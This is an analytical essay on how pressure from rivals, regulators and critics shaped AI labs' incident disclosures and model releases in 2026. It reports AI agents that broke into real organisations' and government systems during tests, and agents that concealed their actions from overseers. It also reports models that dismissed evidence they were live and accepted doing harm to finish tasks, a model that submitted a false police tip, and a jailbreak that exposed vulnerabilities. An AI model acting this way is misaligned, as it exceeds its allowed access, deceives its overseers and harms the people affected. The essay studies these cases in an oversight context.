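Anthropic says in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that it began checking its own records on July 23 in response to OpenAI's announcement. Staff reviewed 141,006 test runs and by the next day had found three incidents in which a Claude model had got into a real organisation's systems. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic notified the organisations on July 27 and published its report on July 30.

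This account of what caused the search is convincing because a company would rather say that its routine checks had found the problem. Casar (2026) wrote in a follow-up letter that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

OpenAI's announcement may have prompted Anthropic to publish as well as to search. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by July 30 had noticed nothing, so there was no immediate threat of the victims discovering the incidents themselves. Once Anthropic had told them, though, either could have gone public.

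A rival's admission also changes how readers interpret silence. Suppose a lab loses 8 points of reputation for reporting a mild incident and 20 points for an incident as bad as OpenAI's. If readers think there is a 5% chance that a silent lab is hiding something that bad, the lab loses 1 point by saying nothing, so it stays silent. After a rival's admission, readers may put the chance at 50%. The lab would then lose 10 points by staying silent, so it does better to report its milder incident.

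Anthropic's report fits this reasoning. In it, Anthropic commended OpenAI for publishing and then listed ways its own incidents differed, including that it had found them through its own review. But Anthropic's staff could also simply have learned from OpenAI's announcement what to look for.

Meta disclosed similar incidents within days of OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In late July, KQED noted that Google DeepMind, Mistral, xAI and Chinese developers had disclosed nothing comparable, though they may have had incidents too. Anthropic had encouraged other labs to do similar reviews, but a lab that found an incident could still choose not to disclose it.

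An outside tester can also disclose an incident. On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Because the institute ran the tests, it had its own record of the model's actions and didn't depend on Anthropic to reveal them.

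### What the attorneys general asked for

In an August 3 letter, Iowa's attorney general and 14 counterparts told OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of records and warned of court sanctions if it did not (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They demanded that OpenAI not punish staff who reported unlawful or harmful conduct, and asked it to stop the kind of tests that had led to the intrusion. *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026) presented the letter as a demand for transparency, but the letter did not ask OpenAI to publish anything.

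The letter therefore can't explain OpenAI's decision to issue a technical report, which it had promised nearly two weeks earlier, but it could have affected what the report contained. Forlini found the 37-page report notably less technical than Hugging Face's account. It left out the exact instructions OpenAI's researchers had given the agents, as well as examples of the agents' messages that staff had shown at the Black Hat security conference on August 5. Caution about litigation could explain these gaps, but OpenAI quoted other messages in the summary it published on the same day, so its lawyers can't have objected to all such material.

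OpenAI's candour helped the officials investigating it. The attorneys general relied on public reporting and took their description of the tests they wanted stopped from OpenAI's July post. The Alabama Attorney General's subpoena (2026) defines the intrusion partly by that post's title. The legal researchers Arnold and Llerena (2026) had warned in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that while reporting stays voluntary, companies that offer information will face more scrutiny than those that don't.

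Alabama issued its subpoena under a consumer protection law and gave OpenAI until September 14 to answer 16 requests. One is for the name of every employee who has ever raised a safety concern about any model test, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*. The names would go to the state, so the public might not learn anything. Employees who know that a prosecutor may receive their names might be slower to put concerns in writing, which would leave OpenAI with less to disclose after the next incident.

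OpenAI also faces a suit over the intrusion, brought by the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology. The company calls the suit "completely without merit", according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*.

### Reporting laws and OpenAI's request

California's SB 53 was the only one of the three state reporting laws in force that summer, and it probably did not require OpenAI to report the intrusion. SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws share a definition of a critical safety incident. Arnold and Llerena explain that three of its four categories require actual harm, starting at bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

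Arnold and Llerena thought the last condition would be the hardest to meet, because the intrusion caused limited financial damage and no injuries. They wrote in July, when nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR later found that some had, which strengthens the argument that the agents used deception but does not settle the question of catastrophic risk.

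Even if the duty applied, it can't explain the public announcement, because incident reports under SB 53 are confidential.

On August 21 OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law. It wanted developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development. OpenAI had lobbied against the bill in 2025, but said it now wanted to "raise the safety and security bar across the industry", according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

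The request also made commercial sense. OpenAI said its new safeguards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", so a rule imposing similar safeguards on its rivals would reduce its disadvantage. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, thought the changes might be necessary but told Quiroz-Gutierrez that they could also protect established companies from newer ones. SB 53's main duties apply only to large developers, though, so at first the burden would fall mostly on OpenAI's biggest competitors. OpenAI could have had both safety and commercial reasons for the request.

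Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI asked for monitoring and security, but does not mention a request for public disclosure. On August 3, Hugging Face's chief executive had already called for a law to force AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents.

### METR's six days inside OpenAI

OpenAI let three researchers from METR and Redwood Research work inside its San Francisco offices. Embedded assessments like this let outsiders read records that a company won't hand over. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms of the assessment. OpenAI had agreed at the outset that METR could describe them.

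- OpenAI chose the dates in scope, June 26 to July 13. This excluded earlier incidents during training and a later break-in at OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI's internal investigation and its planned fixes were also out of scope.
- The researchers could study the agents' logs only in OpenAI's offices. OpenAI first invited them for two days and then asked them back twice, for six days in all.
- OpenAI could remove any non-public information apart from the general scope and terms of the work. METR wrote that, except where its report said so, OpenAI had removed nothing else that was important to its conclusions.
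- METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning word for word. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the researchers, said in a New York Times story carried by The Indian Express that the team's view of the incident "changed in big ways" over the six days, and that it understood some important points only on the last day. OpenAI had granted the extra days after METR raised questions and noted that the records were incomplete. The right to publish may therefore have given the reviewers some leverage, since OpenAI would not have wanted them to publish a complaint about missing data.

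Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, criticised the review's scope even though his chief scientist took part. He told the newspaper that it covered a small part of what had happened and "arguably not even the most important parts", because he thought the break-in at OpenAI's own systems mattered more. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee at the AI Now Institute, pointed out that outside inspectors get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also have intellectual property to protect. OpenAI replied that it had invited the researchers and supported publication of their report, that the collaboration set "an important precedent", and that it would use the experience to better support future investigations. It didn't explain why it had limited the review as it did. The New York Times is suing OpenAI over copyright, but METR's own report confirms the review's main terms.

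METR's dependence on the labs is harder for outsiders to judge. It took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models and spent roughly $400,000 in credits. In a footnote, METR wrote that it knew its report might discourage labs from inviting reviewers after future incidents, and that this concern affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. METR stands by its conclusions. The footnote gives readers reason to trust the report's claims more than its choices about what to leave out.

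The public still learned more than it would have from OpenAI's report alone. OpenAI covered the whole two months of agent activity, but METR gave much more detail about the week of the attack.

Anthropic later agreed to broader terms with METR. Its initial agreement lasts eight weeks and can be extended. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and interview employees, who may share confidential information. Anthropic first mentioned talks with METR on July 30, the day after OpenAI announced its own review, so OpenAI's example may have influenced the form of Anthropic's disclosure as well as its timing.

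### How Anthropic's account changed

The planned review led Anthropic to disclose a fourth incident before METR had published anything. While collecting files for METR in August, staff found a set of transcripts of the incident that the July search had missed. The incident dated from January 2026, and Anthropic reported it on September 9. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious.

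Anthropic also revised its explanation in the September report. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because a misconfigured test had given the models internet access they had been told they lacked. By August 31 it blamed both. In September it wrote that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that they were on the real internet, and had been willing to do harm to complete their tasks. It said it should not have made such strong claims in July based on what the models had said they believed, and that its wish to disclose quickly had limited the first analysis.

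The correction is credible because it makes Anthropic's models look worse. It also shows that fast disclosures may be wrong, and a lab under pressure has reason to prefer the more flattering interpretation. Readers who saw only the July report would have judged the models too favorably.

Casar's letters may have had some influence. Anthropic answered the first on August 24, and on September 2 Casar called the answers insufficient. He asked for a report as deep as OpenAI's, including the results of follow-up experiments that Anthropic had mentioned. Anthropic's September report contained many such results. But the second letter probably came too late to matter, because Anthropic had already done experiments by August 24 and had promised on August 31 to share more in the coming weeks. The first letter could have encouraged that promise, though Anthropic already expected in July that an outside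 review would have access to all the transcripts.

### Government websites and a false police tip

Outsiders can sometimes discover an incident without help from the lab or the victim. Researchers at Transluce, which studies the behaviour of AI systems, and other organisations searched public web archives for traces of agents' requests to websites. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu et al., 2026) reported on September 30 that agents had used aggressive methods to seek public data from the websites of several US federal departments, state agencies and a Canadian federal agency. The researchers found no case of an agent obtaining non-public information.

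OpenAI had disclosed some cases itself a few days earlier. Chief executive Sam Altman described an "extensive and ongoing review" of its agents' internet use in Associated Press' *OpenAI Says Its Models Engaged With US Government Websites* (2026). Outlook India's *In America, OpenAI's "Rogue" AI Agents Are Now Showing Up* reports that the company disclosed incidents involving the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, while Transluce found one involving the Department of Education, which OpenAI said it was still investigating. Transluce could not clearly attribute some of the wider activity to OpenAI, a weakness of finding incidents from the outside.

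OpenAI's review had begun before these reports. On September 10, OpenAI told Australia's government about an incident on June 18, according to Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia*. The subpoena, the July promise to notify affected services and the prospect of outsiders finding more cases could all have encouraged OpenAI to publish in September, but the dates don't show which of them did.

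Anthropic's October report is a clearer example of voluntary disclosure. On July 18, its Claude Haiku 4.5 model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website during an automated test. The website's filter marked the tip as spam, and police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on October 7. Anthropic published its report two days later. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the company also notified the other government agencies involved and briefed the White House.

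According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*, Anthropic had told the police that it planned to publish a report, so the police's public complaint can't have been the reason for publishing it. A month earlier, the company had promised to regularly publish what it learned about its models' behaviour. Other pressures had built up by then, including Casar's questions and a pledge on self-policing that AI executives signed with President Trump in September. Trump called the pledge "morally binding", but it did not have the force of law.

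The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip, on September 28, and another nine to tell the police. In July it had notified the affected organisations three days after finding the incidents. SB 53 allows 15 days to report a critical incident to California, but a false tip that injured nobody would almost certainly not count as one.

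## How pressure affects which models are released

Outside pressure can change whether a lab releases a model, when, and who may use it. These effects are often easier to see than changes to a document, because customers notice when a model disappears and executives sometimes say what they had planned to release. The most direct pressure so far came from the US government in June 2026, when it made Anthropic withdraw two models and asked OpenAI to limit the launch of one of its own.

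### The order to Anthropic

On June 12, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order barring foreign users, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*. The department used an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes as unprecedented the government's use of export controls on AI models and access to them.

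Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, but the company understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) cites media reports that Amazon researchers found they could make Fable reveal software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question, and took the finding to the White House. Amazon is one of Anthropic's biggest investors but also sells rival models.

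Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said the technique had exposed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Dozens of security executives signed a letter describing the ability as normal for any model that can write secure code. Anthropic and many of the signatories depend on such models, so they aren't neutral, but the government did not publish its evidence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that the government had not published the order either.

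Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that Mythos 5 returned to some American organisations on June 26. Four days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the export controls. In a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he cited an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. Anthropic reopened Fable 5 on July 1.

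Anthropic was already selling the models and said it disagreed with the order, so without the order the models would have stayed on sale.

### OpenAI's limited launch

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on June 26 to about 20 companies that the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Two White House offices had asked for the limit. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

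Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the limited preview "bad news" and said the company had been planning an "open access launch". Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes his post and an Axios report that the administration cleared a broad launch on July 8. The government's request therefore delayed the public release by about two weeks. Outsiders can rarely measure the effect of pressure this precisely, because labs seldom announce the plans they abandon.

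The request also gave officials a say over individual customers. Altman told staff that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis" during the preview, according to The Decoder. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI presented its cooperation as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's. But OpenAI said it did not want this kind of process to become "the long-term default", according to the risk analysis firm RANE (2026).

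### Why some call it licensing

President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on June 2. According to Just Security, he had pulled an earlier draft in May, hours before its signing ceremony, over concerns that it could slow American companies competing with China. The draft would have let the government examine a model for up to 90 days before release, and the signed version cut this to 30.

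The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* directs agencies to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether an upcoming model is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides this with the help of classified tests of the model's hacking abilities. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners.

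The order states that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence for releasing AI models. This did not help Anthropic, because the Commerce Department used export controls instead.

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one. The shutdown of Anthropic's models showed other labs what the government could do. Two weeks later, OpenAI accepted a "request" and waited for permission to launch widely. Analysts with different politics reached a similar conclusion. On the day GPT-5.6 launched, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the order a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, used similar words in Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry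 concerns* (2026).

The administration says the framework is voluntary and that its interventions protected national security. The order sets no penalty for developers that decline to take part, and the government cleared all the models within three weeks. Just Security argued that a mandatory permit system without a basis in statute would quickly fail in court. But a lab whose newest product is offline loses customers while it waits for a court ruling, which may be why Anthropic complied the same evening and sent technical staff to Washington to argue its case.

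"Licensing in practice" seems a fair description of June and early July, because two leading labs could not sell their best models to the public without officials' agreement. A normal licensing law would also specify what a company has to prove and how it can appeal, but no published rule did either. Even critics of the June order accept that governments may sometimes need to stop a release. Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The Center for American Progress wants Congress to create a temporary power to block releases, with mandatory disclosure and court review.

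The interventions may also make labs more guarded about what their models can do. CSIS traces the administration's interest in reviewing models to Anthropic's April announcement that Mythos could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. A lab that expects a striking result to draw government attention has a reason to describe it less dramatically. This might not help much, because the June order reportedly began with tests that Amazon ran after Fable's release.

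### What the public can learn about the reviews

On August 4 the administration briefed a handful of companies on the finished framework, which it said it would not publish. Most of what the public knows comes from unnamed people who described the framework to reporters. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. During the 30-day review the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it, and the company would have to limit its own employees' access.

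Nolan (2026) points out in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the last rule would affect labs' internal use of unreleased models, about which disclosure laws require little public information. It is unclear from the reports how strict the limit is or whether any lab has accepted it.

The government has reasons for some of this secrecy, since a published hacking test would be easier for a lab to train for and might show attackers which skills the government fears most. But a White House spokesperson also defended withholding material that isn't classified, saying "that doesn’t mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (TechRadar, *Federal agencies sued*). Companies that weren't invited to the briefing may be reluctant to volunteer for a review whose terms they haven't seen.

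Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued four federal offices on September 1 to obtain the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis for the reviews, according to Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*. The government agreed with the group that month on a narrower request, but on October 30 it refused to release anything. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the government's list of the withheld records, which total 60 pages:

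- The framework itself takes up seven pages and has the date July 31.
- A draft of the executive order, also seven pages, is the record the government identified as covering its legal authority.
- The other 28 records, 46 pages in all, are messages to AI labs naming the partners cleared for early access to a covered model.

The government justified the refusal on several grounds, including "grave damage to national security" and the protection of confidential business information. It said the partners' names came from customer lists it had received in confidence. So labs may also prefer to keep this part of the process secret.

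The listed messages date from June 25 to September 17, so the reviews evidently continued after the June emergency. Officials were still clearing partners more than two months after they had approved the wide release of GPT-5.6. Outsiders cannot tell how often the government refused a partner or delayed a model.

The government also published less about AI models even as it became more involved in their release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests AI models, has pre-release testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The administration told the center to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies put the executive order into effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the Wall Street Journal.

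### What critics can get withdrawn

Public criticism has also led labs to withdraw models, but usually only from the place where the embarrassing output appeared.

In November 2022 Meta released a public demonstration of Galactica, a language model trained on millions of scientific papers and other reference works, and promoted it as a tool that could summarise research and write encyclopedia articles. Scientists quickly showed that it invented papers, attributed them to real researchers and wrote confident nonsense, including an article on the history of bears in space. Meta took the demonstration down after three days. The criticism was clearly the reason, since companies don't normally launch public demonstrations for such a short time, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, complained on Twitter about the people who had misused it.

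But Meta left the model's weights and the research paper available to researchers, so the criticism ended only casual public use. It also seems to have had little influence on Meta's wider policy. Three months later the company shared LLaMA's weights with approved researchers, and someone soon leaked them. In June 2023 two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, criticising the leak and the risk of misuse. The next month Meta released Llama 2 for the public to download, including most businesses.

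Google responded similarly to a senator in 2025. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, wrote to Google in late October that its Gemma model had invented a rape allegation against her, with links to news articles that did not exist or did not support it. She told Google to shut the model down until the company could control it. Within days, Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where people can try its models. It said it had built Gemma for developers, not for consumers asking factual questions, and it kept the model available to developers. People could still download the weights.

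Google did what a critic might reasonably ask of a public website, but not what Blackburn had demanded. In both cases the lab gave up something of little commercial value, so these responses to critics are weak evidence of how a lab would respond if critics wanted it to withdraw a profitable model. Anthropic had more to lose from its order, since Fable 5 was its newest product and the company said it served hundreds of millions of people.

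### Llama in Europe

Regulation can also affect releases without any official asking for a change. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its coming multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, in the European Union because of "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". The licence for the first of these models, released that September, gave no rights to people living in the EU or companies based there, though they could still use products built with the models. Meta used the same restriction for Llama 4 in 2025.

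Meta's main concern seems to have been older privacy law rather than the EU AI Act, which became law in summer 2024. That June, Ireland's data protection regulator had asked Meta to postpone training AI on Europeans' Facebook and Instagram posts, and Meta had agreed. Meta also continued to offer its text-only Llama models in the EU, although the AI Act covers those too.

Meta planned to offer the multimodal models in Britain, whose privacy law is almost the same as the EU's. This suggests Meta worried more about how EU regulators would apply the law than about the law's text. Withholding the models from the EU may also have been a bargaining move, because Meta was lobbying for looser rules and the missing product gave European businesses a reason to lobby too.

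When companies hold products back from Europe, the European Commission usually replies that they are welcome to offer them there as long as they follow EU rules, which leaves the decision to the company. This is legally correct, since no regulator had banned the models, but a rule can influence a release without prohibiting it. In this case Europeans lost access to some models and got no extra documentation in return, because Llama 4 was released without a technical report anywhere.

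The effect was also incomplete, because copies were easy to find once Meta had put the weights online, and the licence could deter a law-abiding company much more effectively than a hobbyist.

### The pulls on open weights

Labs that consider releasing weights face pressure both to release them and to withhold them. Critics of closed models say that a few companies should not control a technology that everyone depends on, and that outside researchers need the weights to study it. Other critics warn that users can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model and that the lab can't withdraw it afterwards. The Commerce Department could remove Fable 5 from the market within hours only because Anthropic ran the model on computers it controlled or rented.

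OpenAI released no language model with open weights between GPT-2 in 2019 and the summer of 2025. People criticized it for this for years and joked about its name. Elon Musk, a co-founder, sued the company in 2024, accusing it of abandoning its mission to develop AI openly for the public's benefit, but OpenAI did not change its policy at the time.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open model that came close to OpenAI's best reasoning model. Less than two weeks later Altman wrote that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source and needed a different strategy. In August 2025 OpenAI released two open models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Altman told CNBC that month that one factor in the decision was OpenAI's worry about developers around the world building mostly on Chinese models.

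Chinese competition can explain why OpenAI changed course in January 2025, but the complaints can't, because they were much the same before and after. The complaints may still have helped by giving OpenAI a ready-made justification, and the Trump administration was also encouraging American open models by the summer of 2025.

Security objections affected how OpenAI released the models. The company postponed the launch in July, saying that it needed more safety tests because it could not take the weights back once released. Its researchers retrained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, and reported that it still did not reach the company's "High" risk level. They published a paper on the method along with the model card. OpenAI therefore published safety evidence that it would not have needed for a closed model, and released the models a few weeks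 later than planned.

Meta moved away from open models. In July 2024 Zuckerberg published an essay arguing that open-source AI was the best path for Meta and the world, partly because Meta did not make its money by selling access to models. A year later he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Meta relaunched its AI work in 2026 with Muse Spark, a closed model.

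Zuckerberg gave safety as the reason, but the change also followed a disappointing reception for Llama 4 and enormous spending on researchers and data centres, which gave Meta more reason to sell its models. OpenAI and Meta faced much the same critics and laws during this period but moved in opposite directions, so their changing commercial positions explain both decisions better than outside pressure on open weights does.

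The administration's 2026 framework may alter these incentives. According to Axios, it exempts open models and explicitly does not restrict them after release, so a lab could in principle avoid a 30-day review by publishing the weights. But Nolan reports that smaller and open-source labs worry that customers will choose closed models because the government has approved them. The exemption also covers the models that worry U.S. officials most, such as those from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, though an American review could hardly stop a Chinese company from publishing weights online.

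### When a lab limits its own model

Two months before the June order, Anthropic restricted a model on its own initiative. It announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and said the model could find and exploit vulnerabilities in major operating systems without human help. Anthropic gave access only to about 50 organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools.

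No law required Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview, and the company wrote that its Responsible Scaling Policy, which didn't cover cyberattacks at the time, didn't require it either. The restriction is therefore good evidence that a lab will sometimes hold back a valuable product over security, although Anthropic may have had other motives. The model needed a great deal of computing power, so Anthropic might have struggled to serve millions of customers. If criminals had used the model for a wave of attacks, lawsuits and new laws would probably have followed, and a sensible company would consider that risk before anyone threatened to sue or regulate it.

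The government soon became involved in this decision too. When Anthropic planned to extend access to about 70 more organisations, the White House objected, citing national security and doubts that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both them and the government. The objection meant that Anthropic might not be free to lift a limit it had chosen itself.

The public learned much more about why Anthropic chose to limit a model in April than about why the government ordered it to accept a limit in June. Anthropic published a system card of more than 200 pages, which included the test results that had persuaded it to restrict the model. The government sent its order in a private letter, so the public had to rely on Anthropic's account. OpenAI's limited launch fell between the two, because OpenAI announced the government's request and described its own safeguards but could not publish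 the government's reasoning.

A lab's willingness to release a model also says little about how much it will write about it.

| Model | Who could use it at launch | Main report at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic, 2026) | About 50 organisations | System card of more than 200 pages |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI, 2025) | Anyone, with open weights | Model card and a paper on worst-case misuse |
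| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI, 2025) | Any paying developer | No system card |
| Llama 4 (Meta, 2025) | Most people outside the EU, with open weights | No technical report |

Even a long report on a withheld model is hard for outsiders to check. Few could use Mythos Preview, so most readers had to trust Anthropic's hacking results, except where its partners and official testers confirmed them. By contrast, anyone with enough computing power could test Llama 4 and find faults that Meta had not reported.
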